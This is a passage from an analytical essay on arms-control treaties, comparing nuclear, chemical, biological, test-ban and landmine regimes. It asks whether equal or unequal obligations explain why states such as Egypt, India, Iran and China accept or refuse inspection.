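Egypt says it will not accept the Protocol until Israel joins the NPT. This is a complaint about unequal treatment, but it concerns a state outside the treaty, so Egypt's condition would still be unmet if the five nuclear powers accepted full inspection. The demand also fits the assurance view, since Egypt would be accepting closer inspection while its nuclear-armed neighbour accepted none. Gibbons (2022), in *Mixed Success in Promoting a New Safeguards Agreement*, gives more weight to anti-Americanism and the rejection of American leadership under President Hosni Mubarak.

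Some governments that cite Israel as their reason for refusing the Additional Protocol may be sincere, while others may be using it as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. Between 2004 and 2006 the IAEA found discrepancies that pointed to undeclared work with nuclear material in Egypt, and without the Protocol it had limited means of following them up. Syria has also cited Israel, and the IAEA's board found that it had failed to declare a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.

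Saudi Arabia has relied less on principle. Its officials insist on a right to enrich uranium, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that the kingdom would develop a nuclear bomb if Iran did. That suggests the government is keeping its options open because it doubts Iran's restraint. Carlson argues that no country has a legitimate reason to refuse the Protocol, since its text lets states manage inspectors' access to protect commercial and security interests. His argument is too sweeping when applied to states that object to accepting new duties that others escape. It is more persuasive against the claim that inspections would expose secrets.

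Washington has also stopped pressing Saudi Arabia as hard as theories of American pressure would predict. According to Carlson, an agreement announced in 2026 but still unpublished would have the United States cooperate with the kingdom on nuclear power without requiring the Protocol. The two countries would spend two years studying whether enrichment made commercial sense. If they decided it did, they would enrich uranium together. If not, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment independently after ten years. The neighbouring United Arab Emirates had accepted the Protocol and renounced enrichment in 2009. Its agreement with Washington also promised terms no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear state in the Middle East, so it had bargained for protection against this kind of inequality.

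Iran has treated the Protocol as something to trade. It began applying the Protocol voluntarily in 2003, after inspectors discovered undeclared activities, and later suspended it. It resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal, which lifted sanctions in return for limits on its programme, and stopped after President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018. This fits the interest view, which predicts that a state will accept inspection when it receives something in return and end it when the reward disappears. Iran could answer that it was responding to a broken promise.

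Gibbons and Robinson argue that accepting the Protocol is the strongest signal a state can send that it supports the non-proliferation regime and has no military intentions. This would explain why so many governments accepted a burden that the five nuclear powers largely avoid. Each government gained credibility with its neighbours and suppliers, and would have done so even if the nuclear powers had accepted nothing. But accepting the Protocol is only informative if refusing it raises suspicion, so the argument implies that Brazil and Egypt, which refused it, have lost some trust.

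States that refused the Protocol lost little materially. NTI records that G8 summits repeatedly endorsed it as a condition of nuclear supply, while several G8 members considered selling reactors to states that had refused it, including Egypt. Canada's threats to Italy and South Korea in 1975 had been far more specific. Suppliers seldom applied serious pressure, so the holdouts' refusals do not show that a sense of injustice outweighs it.

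### Why the review conferences failed

The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document. The conferences work by consensus, so a single government can block a text that nearly everyone else would accept. These failures therefore don't by themselves show that members are losing patience with the treaty's inequality, though commentators often cite them as evidence of it.

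In 2015 the United States, with British and Canadian support, blocked the review conference's final document over a plan to convene a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. This failure was the most closely tied to the old bargain, since the zone was part of the deal that secured the treaty's extension in 1995. But the states that blocked the document were defending Israel's position, and the aggrieved Arab governments wanted the document adopted.

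Chatham House notes that Russia alone prevented agreement at the 2022 review conference. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February and objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its forces occupied. Non-nuclear states spoke at length about disarmament at the conference, but this did not decide the outcome.

The decisive dispute in 2026 was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball report that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, decided not to submit the draft to the conference.

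The dispute with Iran was mainly between countries at war, although Iran did complain that the nuclear powers had kept their arsenals, and could reasonably call it unfair that two nuclear-armed states had bombed a non-nuclear one. The 1990 conference is a better example of inequality causing failure. Non-aligned states blocked its final document because it did not press hard enough for a test ban.

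Unequal obligations were more visible in the revisions to the 2026 draft before it collapsed. An early version stated that the treaty's indefinite extension did not entitle anyone to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely. According to the United Nations, the fourth revision no longer included that principle, criticism of modernised arsenals, or a reference to replacing the expired American-Russian treaty on long-range weapons. In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, accused the five nuclear-weapon states of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against non-nuclear states.

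The non-nuclear states won one of these arguments, keeping a call to ratify the test ban that Washington wanted to delete. They gave way on most of the others. Viet said that more than one section had caused difficulties, so they might not all have accepted the final text. But the New Agenda Coalition afterwards said that many non-nuclear states had shown considerable flexibility, which suggests they were not about to leave.

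### The nuclear ban treaty

The strongest protest against the NPT's inequality came in 2017, when 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans nuclear weapons equally for all its members. More than 70 states have joined it, and none of them has left the NPT as a result.

The new treaty reinforces the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that a non-nuclear party without a basic safeguards agreement must bring one into force within 18 months. States angry enough to write a rival treaty therefore promised again to accept inspections from which the five nuclear powers are largely exempt.

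The negotiators of the nuclear ban treaty did not require every party to accept the Additional Protocol, the stricter version of inspections. A party that had the Protocol when the treaty took effect must keep it, but one without it need not adopt it. If states refused the Protocol mainly because the NPT divides them into two classes, we would expect them to accept it in a treaty with equal rules. Brazil, one of the ban's leading sponsors, has signed it and still refuses the Protocol. Its diplomats could reply that the ban is not equal in practice, since no nuclear-armed state has joined. Negotiators may also have kept the requirements light to attract more members.

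Whether a state joined the ban depended heavily on its alliances. No NATO member has joined, and neither have Japan, South Korea or Australia, all of which rely on American nuclear protection. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the negotiations, and it cast the only vote against. Many of the states that joined had no such protection to lose. In 2020 the Trump administration wrote to governments that had ratified or acceded to the ban. Shaw recounts that it told them they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw. None withdrew, and the ban entered into force in January 2021.

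## Equal bans with and without inspection: chemical and biological weapons

Brazil refuses the Additional Protocol, but it declares its chemical plants every year and accepts international inspection of them. India and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, but they also declare their chemical plants every year and accept inspection. All three countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which set equal rules for their members, although only the CWC has inspectors.

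The BWC and the CWC have almost the same number of parties, so a ban can attract nearly every state without inspection. It is harder to tell what inspection adds, because the treaties differ in other ways. The BWC dates from the Cold War and the CWC from just after it. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the BWC required little more of it, but it still had a large chemical arsenal when it signed the CWC. The CWC also combined inspection with trade penalties and a permanent organisation. If a state joined only the CWC, any of these differences could be the reason. The decisions of particular governments are therefore better evidence of inspection's effect than the number of parties.

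### How chemical inspection works

Peaceful industries use many of the ingredients of chemical weapons. Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink, becomes mustard agent in one step, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The convention therefore bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. A company may make them for peaceful uses, in amounts that fit those uses.

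For inspection, the convention sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents such as sarin and the ingredients one step away from them, which have little or no commercial use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals have many. A fourth category covers factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals and could switch to making weapons. The thresholds below come from the 1993 study, and the site counts come from OPCW (2025), the inspectorate's report on its work in 2024.

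| Category | Yearly amount that requires a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection | Notice of inspection | Inspectable sites, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams | All declared sites | 24 hours | 28 in 24 states |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 229 in 24 states |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 374 in 31 states |
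| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 4,441 in 80 states |

Each government collects figures from its companies and sends them to the OPCW by the end of March. Inspectors then visit some of the sites to check the figures and look for signs of weapons production. Routine visits last up to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 plant and up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant. Companies may cover sensitive equipment to protect trade secrets.

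In 2024 the OPCW made 200 of these industry inspections. It visited 18 per cent of the inspectable Schedule 2 sites and 3 per cent of the plants in the fourth category. At that rate, each plant in the fourth category would be inspected about once every thirty years. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance, but they found issues that needed further attention on eleven visits.

Routine visits cover only declared sites. A party that suspects secret production elsewhere can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory. The accusing state need not name the exact site until twelve hours before the inspectors reach the country, as Kathleen Bailey, a former US arms control official, told senators at a hearing on ratification (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). The host can negotiate over which rooms and records the inspectors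 see.

No party requested a challenge inspection through 2024. Governments may fear retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspection finds nothing. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter cheating, but members' confidence in the convention has had to rest mainly on routine inspections and on special investigations, such as those in Syria.

### The burden on China

The thresholds are the same for every party. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, the instructions that India's national authority (NACWC) gives to Indian firms, lists the same Schedule 2 amounts that apply to American firms. But countries with large chemical industries have far more plants above the thresholds.

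China has the most chemical industry sites subject to inspection. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) counts 1,450 declarable sites for 2022. Of these, 1,390 were large enough for inspection, about 28 per cent of the world total. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists only 90 parties that declared any relevant activity for 2024. Most members therefore accepted a system of industrial inspection that hardly affects them, much as most states would under a high compute threshold for AI.

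The convention reduces the inequality by limiting how many Schedule 3 and other chemical plants inspectors can visit in one country each year. China has more than a quarter of the inspectable plants, so its proportional share of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 would have been about 56. But China reported only 84 industry inspections between 2018 and April 2023, about a tenth of the 804 that the OPCW carried out worldwide from 2018 to 2022.

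China still wants a lighter burden. It opposes new demands on industry and asks for a "balanced geographical distribution" of inspections, which would favour the country with the most plants. In its 2023 report, China did not object to the thresholds themselves.

The convention also gives China a benefit that few other parties receive, because it obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China at the end of the Second World War. By the end of 2024, according to the OPCW, Japan had destroyed 118,620 of the roughly 153,700 weapons that China had declared. China complains that Japan has missed four deadlines, but without the convention China would have had no inspectorate or agreed timetable to appeal to.

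### Why American companies supported inspection

When the convention opened for signature, the United States had roughly 20,000 chemical plants and about a third of the world's production capacity. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American capacity, had supported a ban since 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment explains that these companies no longer made chemical weapons and that opposing a ban would have damaged their reputation. They also wanted to influence the rules before governments imposed them.

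A 1997 White House paper, the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, says that the chemical industry helped write the rules on inspections and trade secrets and tested them in seven trial inspections. Companies could therefore find out how much an inspector might learn, and change the procedures, before the rules bound them.

In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators to extend inspection beyond the plants that made the listed chemicals, with random inspections of any chemical plant capable of making weapons or their ingredients. Most of the plants that made the listed chemicals were in Western countries, so the original plan would have burdened Western firms more than others. The broader inspections would spread the visits among more countries and also make cheating harder.

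The US government at first liked the idea, then worried that it would expose secret military sites. Some developing countries feared for their young chemical industries. The negotiators adopted a narrower version, but it still spread the burden across many more states. None of the three schedules has inspectable sites in more than 31 states, whereas the fourth category has them in 80. Western companies had asked for a fairer division of the burden, and they got it because inspectors could check more plants.

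Opponents in the US Senate argued that the association spoke for large companies. Jesse Helms, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said it represented 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who thought big firms' skill in dealing with regulators was a barrier to smaller competitors. Bailey warned of espionage. In one trial at an industrial plant, soil and water samples from outside the buildings had revealed the product and some details of how the company made it.

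The administration replied that small firms would have little to do. It expected the treaty to cover about 2,000 plants, more than 90 per cent of which would only have to fill in a short form each year. About 140 companies were likely to receive routine inspections. This was a better reply to the complaint about paperwork than to the one about espionage, since a firm can lose a trade secret in a single visit. The industry seems to have accepted that risk partly because staying out would also have cost it money.

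### Trade penalties for staying out

The convention restricts trade between its parties and other states. Parties may not send Schedule 1 chemicals to non-parties. Since April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, they have not been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties either. They may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-parties if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals will be used for permitted purposes. CustomsMobile's *Prohibition on exports and imports of Schedule 2 chemicals* reproduces the American version of the Schedule 2 ban, which was still in force in February 2026.

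The United States had insisted on these penalties under Presidents Reagan and Bush, as Senator Joseph Biden reminded the committee in 1997. They were meant to put pressure on hostile states, but they now threatened American exporters if the United States did not ratify. The industry estimated that the restrictions would then put 500 to 600 million dollars of trade a year at risk. In a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, Fred Webber, the association's president, put the industry's exports at 60 billion dollars. The trade at risk was equal to about 1 per cent of that, which was enough to give the companies a reason to lobby.

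The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a critical paper from a conservative research group, suggested that the association supported the treaty because it hoped to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran. Trade was certainly one of the association's motives. But the industry began supporting a ban in 1978, long before the penalties could threaten it, so the penalties are unlikely to have been the original reason for its support.

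The United States and China both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. Trade penalties may explain why both joined, but not why they joined that week, since the Schedule 2 trade ban was three years away. Founding members would have a say in the new organisation and could supply its first inspectors. Each country could also see that the other was about to join, which fits Kaplow's view that states restrain themselves when they expect others to do the same.

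States outside the Chemical Weapons Convention can still buy many chemicals. The OPCW reports that seven parties declared exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-parties. For a state with a small industry, or with a strong security reason to stay out, the penalty for not joining is mostly an inconvenience.

### The dispute over the Australia Group

Some parties to the chemical convention also have trouble buying chemicals and equipment. After United Nations investigators found in 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, several Western governments discovered that their companies had supplied some of the materials. Australia invited these governments to coordinate their export controls, and the Australia Group first met in 1985. Its members are now 42 countries and the European Union, and it keeps common lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment that need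 an export licence. The lists are not legally binding, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

The group creates unequal access to benefits under a treaty whose prohibitions are equal. Under Article XI of the CWC, parties should not keep restrictions on peaceful chemical trade with each other that are incompatible with their obligations. Iran, Cuba, Pakistan and other importing states have long argued that a country that accepts inspection should not also need permission from a group it does not belong to. The exporters answer that they must be able to refuse a suspicious sale because the convention obliges them not to help anyone make chemical weapons.

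In August 1992, near the end of the negotiations, Australia said on behalf of the group that its members would review their controls, aiming to remove them for parties that fully complied. This helped developing countries accept the text, but the group kept its controls after the convention took effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC*, American industry was assuring senators in 1997 that the treaty "does not trump U.S. export control laws". Importing states could reasonably feel that the exporters had made conflicting promises in Geneva and Washington.

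China and the non-aligned members have since pushed for a plan to carry out Article XI. They obtained decisions on the subject in 2005, 2007, 2009 and 2011, but the controls remain. None of the complaining states has left the convention, which fits the pattern Tannenwald described in the NPT.

Müller wrote in the Hiroshima Report that exporters could only partly calm such resentment by admitting selected critics to their clubs. India, for example, had objected to these clubs for decades before it joined the Australia Group in January 2018. Membership gave India a say in the group's control lists and better credentials as a supplier. Admitting India satisfied one capable middle power, but it did not make the system more equal for countries still outside, such as Iran and Pakistan.

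### Israel, Egypt and the other absentees

Two of the four absentees need little explanation. According to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025), South Sudan sends observers to meetings, while North Korea does not answer the OPCW's invitations. South Sudan therefore seems slow to join rather than opposed.

Egypt says it will not join the chemical weapons treaty while Israel remains outside the NPT, and it gives a similar reason for refusing stricter nuclear safeguards. It objects to giving up chemical weapons while its neighbour keeps nuclear ones, not to any inequality in the treaty's terms. A treaty with equal rules can therefore still look unequal to a government that compares whole arsenals. Egypt's refusal may also be useful for bargaining, since its signature is one of the few things it can withhold.

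Some of Israel's neighbours have had chemical weapons or been suspected of having them. According to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, former OPCW head Ahmet Üzümcü said that Egypt, Israel and North Korea had "regional reasons" for staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. That phrase could refer to fear of a neighbour, a grievance against it, or both.

Other Arab governments shared Egypt's objection in 1993, and several refused to sign. Jordan joined in 1997, Libya in 2004, Lebanon in 2008, Iraq in 2009 and Syria in 2013, although Israel had still not ratified. Libya was ending its isolation from the West, Iraq had a new government after the American invasion, and Syria was facing the threat of American air strikes. That these countries joined with their grievance unresolved suggests that interest and pressure influenced them more than fairness did. Egypt has not faced comparable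 pressure over chemical weapons, and it has received American military aid throughout.

Syria also shows that pressuring a state to join doesn't guarantee compliance. It declared a weapons programme, and inspectors supervised the destruction of what it had declared. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that the OPCW later found Syria had used chemical weapons on several occasions since 2014. Syria's old government had refused to let OPCW investigators in. After it fell in December 2024, its successors promised full cooperation. Verdier's model predicts this kind of cheating when states join under pressure.

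No state left the treaty after Syria cheated, though some would probably have left if membership depended on confidence in others' compliance. Most members had no reason to fear a Syrian attack and did not want chemical weapons themselves, so the violation did not change what they gained from membership.

### How the biological inspection plan collapsed

The BWC's negotiators left out inspection partly because the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors and partly because many officials doubted that biological weapons were useful in war. The Soviet Union joined the treaty as one of its three official sponsors, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Iraq, which had signed the treaty, was also found to have had a biological weapons programme.

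Because of these discoveries, members tried to add inspection. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would bind only the states that accepted it. By early 2001 the draft provided for yearly declarations of biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories, random visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected violations, and a new organisation to run the system.

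On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. The Bush administration thought the protocol would not detect cheating and would put American biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. It also feared that the protocol would weaken the Australia Group's export controls. Iran and other importing countries were also an obstacle, because they had been trying to use the negotiations to restrict those controls, but the United States stopped the talks.

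American officials had a serious technical argument against the protocol. A military chemical attack requires tonnes of material, so quantity thresholds can exempt small chemical plants. But a laboratory can grow a dangerous amount of bacteria from a tiny sample and quickly destroy the evidence. Inspectors would have had to look at many small sites, with less chance of finding anything. Supporters of the protocol accepted that it could not prove a country innocent, but thought that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier.

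The rule would also have had an unequal effect. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and biodefence programme, so it had more secrets to protect from inspectors. The American pharmaceutical industry opposed routine visits, although its trade association had supported the chemical treaty in 1997. A stolen microbe can contain most of what a competitor needs to copy a product, which is seldom true of a chemical sample, so the industry had less to lose from chemical inspections. It also faced no trade penalties for rejecting biological ones.

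European governments still wanted a protocol, but few saw much value in one without the United States. At the BWC's review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The parties could not agree and suspended the meeting for a year, and the treaty still has no inspections.

Even so, membership grew from about 145 states in 2001 to 189 in 2026. No large group of governments made inspection a condition of joining. The United States stayed in the treaty after rejecting the protocol for checking compliance, and the countries that had most wanted the protocol stayed too.

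### The verification talks in 2026

In 2022, a review conference put verification back on the agenda by creating a working group to strengthen the BWC. The group had held nine sessions by August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, describes broad support for the group's draft report. But Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" measures. The group works by consensus, so any one of these states can block the result.

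The draft would set up one body to advise on science, another to promote international cooperation, and a further working group to discuss verification, but no inspectorate. Even if members adopted the whole text, they would still have to decide whether to have inspections, and what kind.

Some of the remaining arguments are about equality. India proposed that any verification apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". Importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them equipment, and exporters want to keep the final decision. On the last day delegates agreed on a paragraph about limits on this trade, but still disputed one of its sub-paragraphs. Poorer states also have trouble using their equal right to take part. When the chair divided the work among several simultaneous groups, some delegations with only one person present could not follow them all.

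Delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, by the end of the session, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure makes agreement look closer than it is, because the remaining text includes the most difficult questions and nothing is final until everyone accepts the whole. The last session is due to run for five days from 7 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

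### Equality, inspection or trade penalties?

The Trench's *Becoming the largest weapon control treaty* recorded that the CWC had 192 parties and the BWC had 173 when Angola joined the CWC in 2015. The gap of 19 has since shrunk to four, although the BWC has gained neither inspectors nor trade penalties. The lack of inspection was evidently not a decisive objection for the states that joined the BWC in those years.

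A more ordinary explanation for much of the gap may be the difference in staffing and outreach. The OPCW has a large permanent staff, and since 2003 it has had a plan to persuade the remaining states to join through visits, invitations and legal help. The BWC had no permanent staff until 2007, and then only three people. Small governments with little interest in either weapon may have joined the treaty whose staff asked them to and helped with the paperwork.

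Trade penalties probably mattered to fewer countries than is often assumed. According to the OPCW, only 59 parties took part in declared transfers of Schedule 2 chemicals in 2023. The other two-thirds of members would have lost little or nothing from a ban on that trade. But in countries with large chemical industries, the penalties gave companies a reason to press for ratification, and the American case suggests that their pressure could influence a close political decision.

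Inspection mattered most to governments that were giving up weapons or exposing valuable industries. George Bush, then vice president, told negotiators working on the chemical weapons ban in 1984 that "each party must have confidence that the other parties are abiding by it". Eight states declared stockpiles under the CWC. The OPCW verified the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of the most dangerous agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023. Washington would have been much less likely to destroy its stocks without some way of checking on Moscow. But it later rejected inspections for biological weapons, so its support for inspection depended on whether it expected to learn more from inspectors abroad than it would reveal to them at home.

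India is the best evidence that equal obligations help bring countries into agreements. For almost thirty years it had rejected the NPT as discriminatory. The Chemical Weapons Convention removed that objection by applying the same terms to everyone, and India ratified it in 1996, declared a stockpile and destroyed it under international inspection. But India was also giving up much less, because it could build nuclear weapons and did not need chemical ones to deter Pakistan or China. In the same year it ratified the convention, India refused to sign the nuclear test ban, which also set one rule for everyone.

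## Equal bans that states refused or left: nuclear tests and landmines

India called for a ban on nuclear tests long before it refused to sign one. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru proposed a halt to testing in 1954, and in 1993 India and the United States co-sponsored the UN resolution that led to negotiations on the test ban treaty (CTBT). Unlike the NPT, the 1996 text gave every party the same duty. India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, still told the General Assembly that India would never sign "this unequal treaty, not now, nor later".

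The Ottawa Convention on landmines also sets one rule for all its parties, and five of them left between December 2025 and February 2026. Equal duties were not enough to bring India into the comprehensive nuclear test ban or to keep Poland in the landmine ban, but the two countries had different reasons.

### Why the same ban costs some states more

A country can build a simple nuclear bomb without testing it, as the United States did with the design it dropped on Hiroshima. Hydrogen bombs and warheads light enough for long-range missiles are much harder to build, and their designers usually need measurements from real explosions. After testing stops, laboratories still use those measurements to check the computer simulations that help keep old warheads working.

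Countries that had already tested many times therefore gave up less under the ban. Approximate test counts for the nine nuclear-armed states show how uneven their positions were.

| State | Tests before the treaty opened in September 1996 | Tests from then to the end of 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | None | Signed only |
| Russia (including the Soviet Union) | 715 | None | Signed; revoked its ratification in 2023 |
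| France | 210 | None | Ratified |
| United Kingdom | 45 | None | Ratified |
| China | 45 | None | Signed only |
| India | 1 | Two rounds in May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | None | Two rounds in May 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | None | 6 | Not signed |
| Israel | None confirmed | None confirmed | Signed only |

France and China had kept testing during the negotiations. China's last test was on 29 July 1996, six weeks before the General Assembly adopted the treaty. The treaty bans explosions but not laboratory research, so the established powers could continue with simulations and "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. India wanted to ban these methods too. The nuclear powers refused, partly because laboratory work made an end to explosions acceptable to their own weapons scientists.

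Most countries gave up almost nothing by accepting the test ban. Germany, Japan and Brazil, for example, had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they had no use for tests. This probably explains the treaty's many ratifications better than its equal terms do.

But the unequal burden doesn't explain all the refusals. The United States had more test data than any other country, so it had the most to gain from stopping all countries from testing. President Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, yet the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that other countries would comply and worried that American warheads would become unreliable with age.

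### India's refusals of 1968 and 1996

According to the Stimson Center (2018), a research group in Washington, India refused to join the NPT on the grounds that it divided the world into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". The complaint was well founded, because China, which first tested in 1964, qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's cut-off date, while India was permanently excluded.

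India also had reason to fear China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962. In 1967 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sent an aide, L. K. Jha, to ask the nuclear powers for protection against a nuclear attack, but he came back without a firm guarantee. A guarantee would not have made the NPT any less discriminatory, so the request suggests that equality was not India's only concern.

By 1996 India was closer to testing again than its speeches suggested. American satellites had detected preparations at its test site in December 1995, and Washington had warned Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao not to go ahead. In June 1996 Ghose told other negotiators that India was refusing the treaty because it contained no timetable for disarmament and let the nuclear powers keep improving their weapons in laboratories. She also said that India's neighbours had weapons programmes, so India could not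 accept limits on its own capability while others kept theirs.

Nobody can know whether India would have signed in return for a timetable, because the nuclear powers never offered one. India could be fairly sure they would not offer one, so demanding it carried little risk.

India's behaviour after its tests is more revealing. In May 1998 it exploded several devices, including what it described as a hydrogen bomb, and then announced that it would stop testing. That September Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the General Assembly that India was ready to conclude talks so that the treaty could take effect within a year. The text had not changed, and no nuclear power had accepted a deadline for disarmament. But India now had its own test data, and it wanted relief from the sanctions that followed the tests. If India changed its position because testing had reduced the unequal effect it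 complained about, then its objection was mainly to its own disadvantage and much less to discrimination as such.

The US Senate's vote against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 removed most of the pressure on India to sign, and India has never signed. It has kept to a voluntary halt on testing, which it reaffirmed in 2008 when it wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to let it buy uranium and reactors. India has thus accepted the restraint, partly in return for trade, while refusing the legal obligation.

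India's complaints of discrimination still seem to have been more than an excuse. Indian governments of different parties had made them since the 1960s, and India accepted inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, whose terms were equal. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister that December, called the nuclear order "nuclear apartheid". A government that talks this way at home will find it hard to sign even a good deal later. India's security and its weapons programme explain when its position changed, but the grievance probably made any agreement harder to accept politically.

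### The rule that 44 states must ratify

The test ban takes effect 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it. These are the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the UN negotiating forum in Geneva, that had nuclear power or research reactors, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, a guide by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Britain, Russia and China insisted on this strict rule because they did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test.

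The rule reassures each state that it won't be legally bound to stop testing until every state that might plausibly build a bomb is bound too. But it is hard to satisfy because all 44 of those states must ratify. If each had a 98 per cent chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance that all of them would ratify would be 0.98⁴⁴, or about 41 per cent. If each had a 95 per cent chance, it would be only about 10 per cent.

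Real governments do not decide independently, and several are waiting for one another. Pakistan voted for the treaty in 1996 but would not sign before India. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published an article around 2010 predicting that China would probably ratify if the United States did, and that this would encourage other holdouts. Indonesia had also said it would wait for the United States, but it changed its mind and ratified in 2012.

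The rule gives some parties more power than others, although their duties are the same. No state is bound by the treaty until Egypt ratifies it, whereas Fiji's ratification is not required. India disliked having this power, because it came with pressure to ratify. The text listed India, against its wishes, among the 44 states whose ratification was required, and provided for a conference on how to speed up ratification if the treaty was not in force after three years. In August 1996 India blocked agreement at the Conference on Disarmament. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

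The test ban treaty still needs ratification by nine states: Egypt, Iran and every nuclear-armed state except Britain and France. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* includes Russia among the nine because Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which reduced the number of required ratifications obtained from 36 to 35.

### Monitoring before the treaty takes effect

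The signatories began building the treaty's monitoring network without waiting for the last nine states to ratify. About nine-tenths of the 337 planned facilities are ready. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, underwater sensors pick up the sound of explosions at sea, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency waves in the air. These three methods can locate an explosion but cannot prove that it was nuclear, so other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A data centre in Vienna shares the results with all signatories, whether or not they have ratified.

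The network detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, in 2006, when the network was only about half built. That test had a yield of less than a kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

Very small explosions are harder to detect, and American officials have accused both Russia and China of carrying them out. Members can use on-site inspections to settle such suspicions only after the treaty enters into force, so a government that refuses to ratify until there are inspections is helping to prevent them.

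The network fits poorly with Kaplow's view that strong verification attracts hesitant states. It works well, yet the nine governments whose ratification matters most have not ratified. It may have reassured other states, but most of them had little to lose by joining.

Russia's revocation of its ratification in November 2023 is just as hard to explain by unequal burdens. President Vladimir Putin presented it as matching the American position, so Russia, which had conducted 715 tests, was in effect demanding equal treatment. The revocation came during the war in Ukraine, when a hint of renewed testing could also put pressure on Western governments. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, called it "a significant step in the wrong direction", according to Arab News' *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Russia gave up very little, because it kept its monitoring stations in the network.

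In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon explained that the planned tests did not involve nuclear explosions, but Putin told Russian officials to prepare proposals for possible tests of their own. The test-ban organisation's annual report, CTBTO (2026), describes how states in every region declared support for the treaty in 2025. Under the 44-state rule, the treaty still cannot enter into force without the consent of the remaining nine states.

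### A landmine ban without the major powers

Any 40 states could bring the landmine convention into force by ratifying it, so no single government could stop it. Its supporters had learned from UN talks in which the main users of mines could block a ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers. At the end, he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026).

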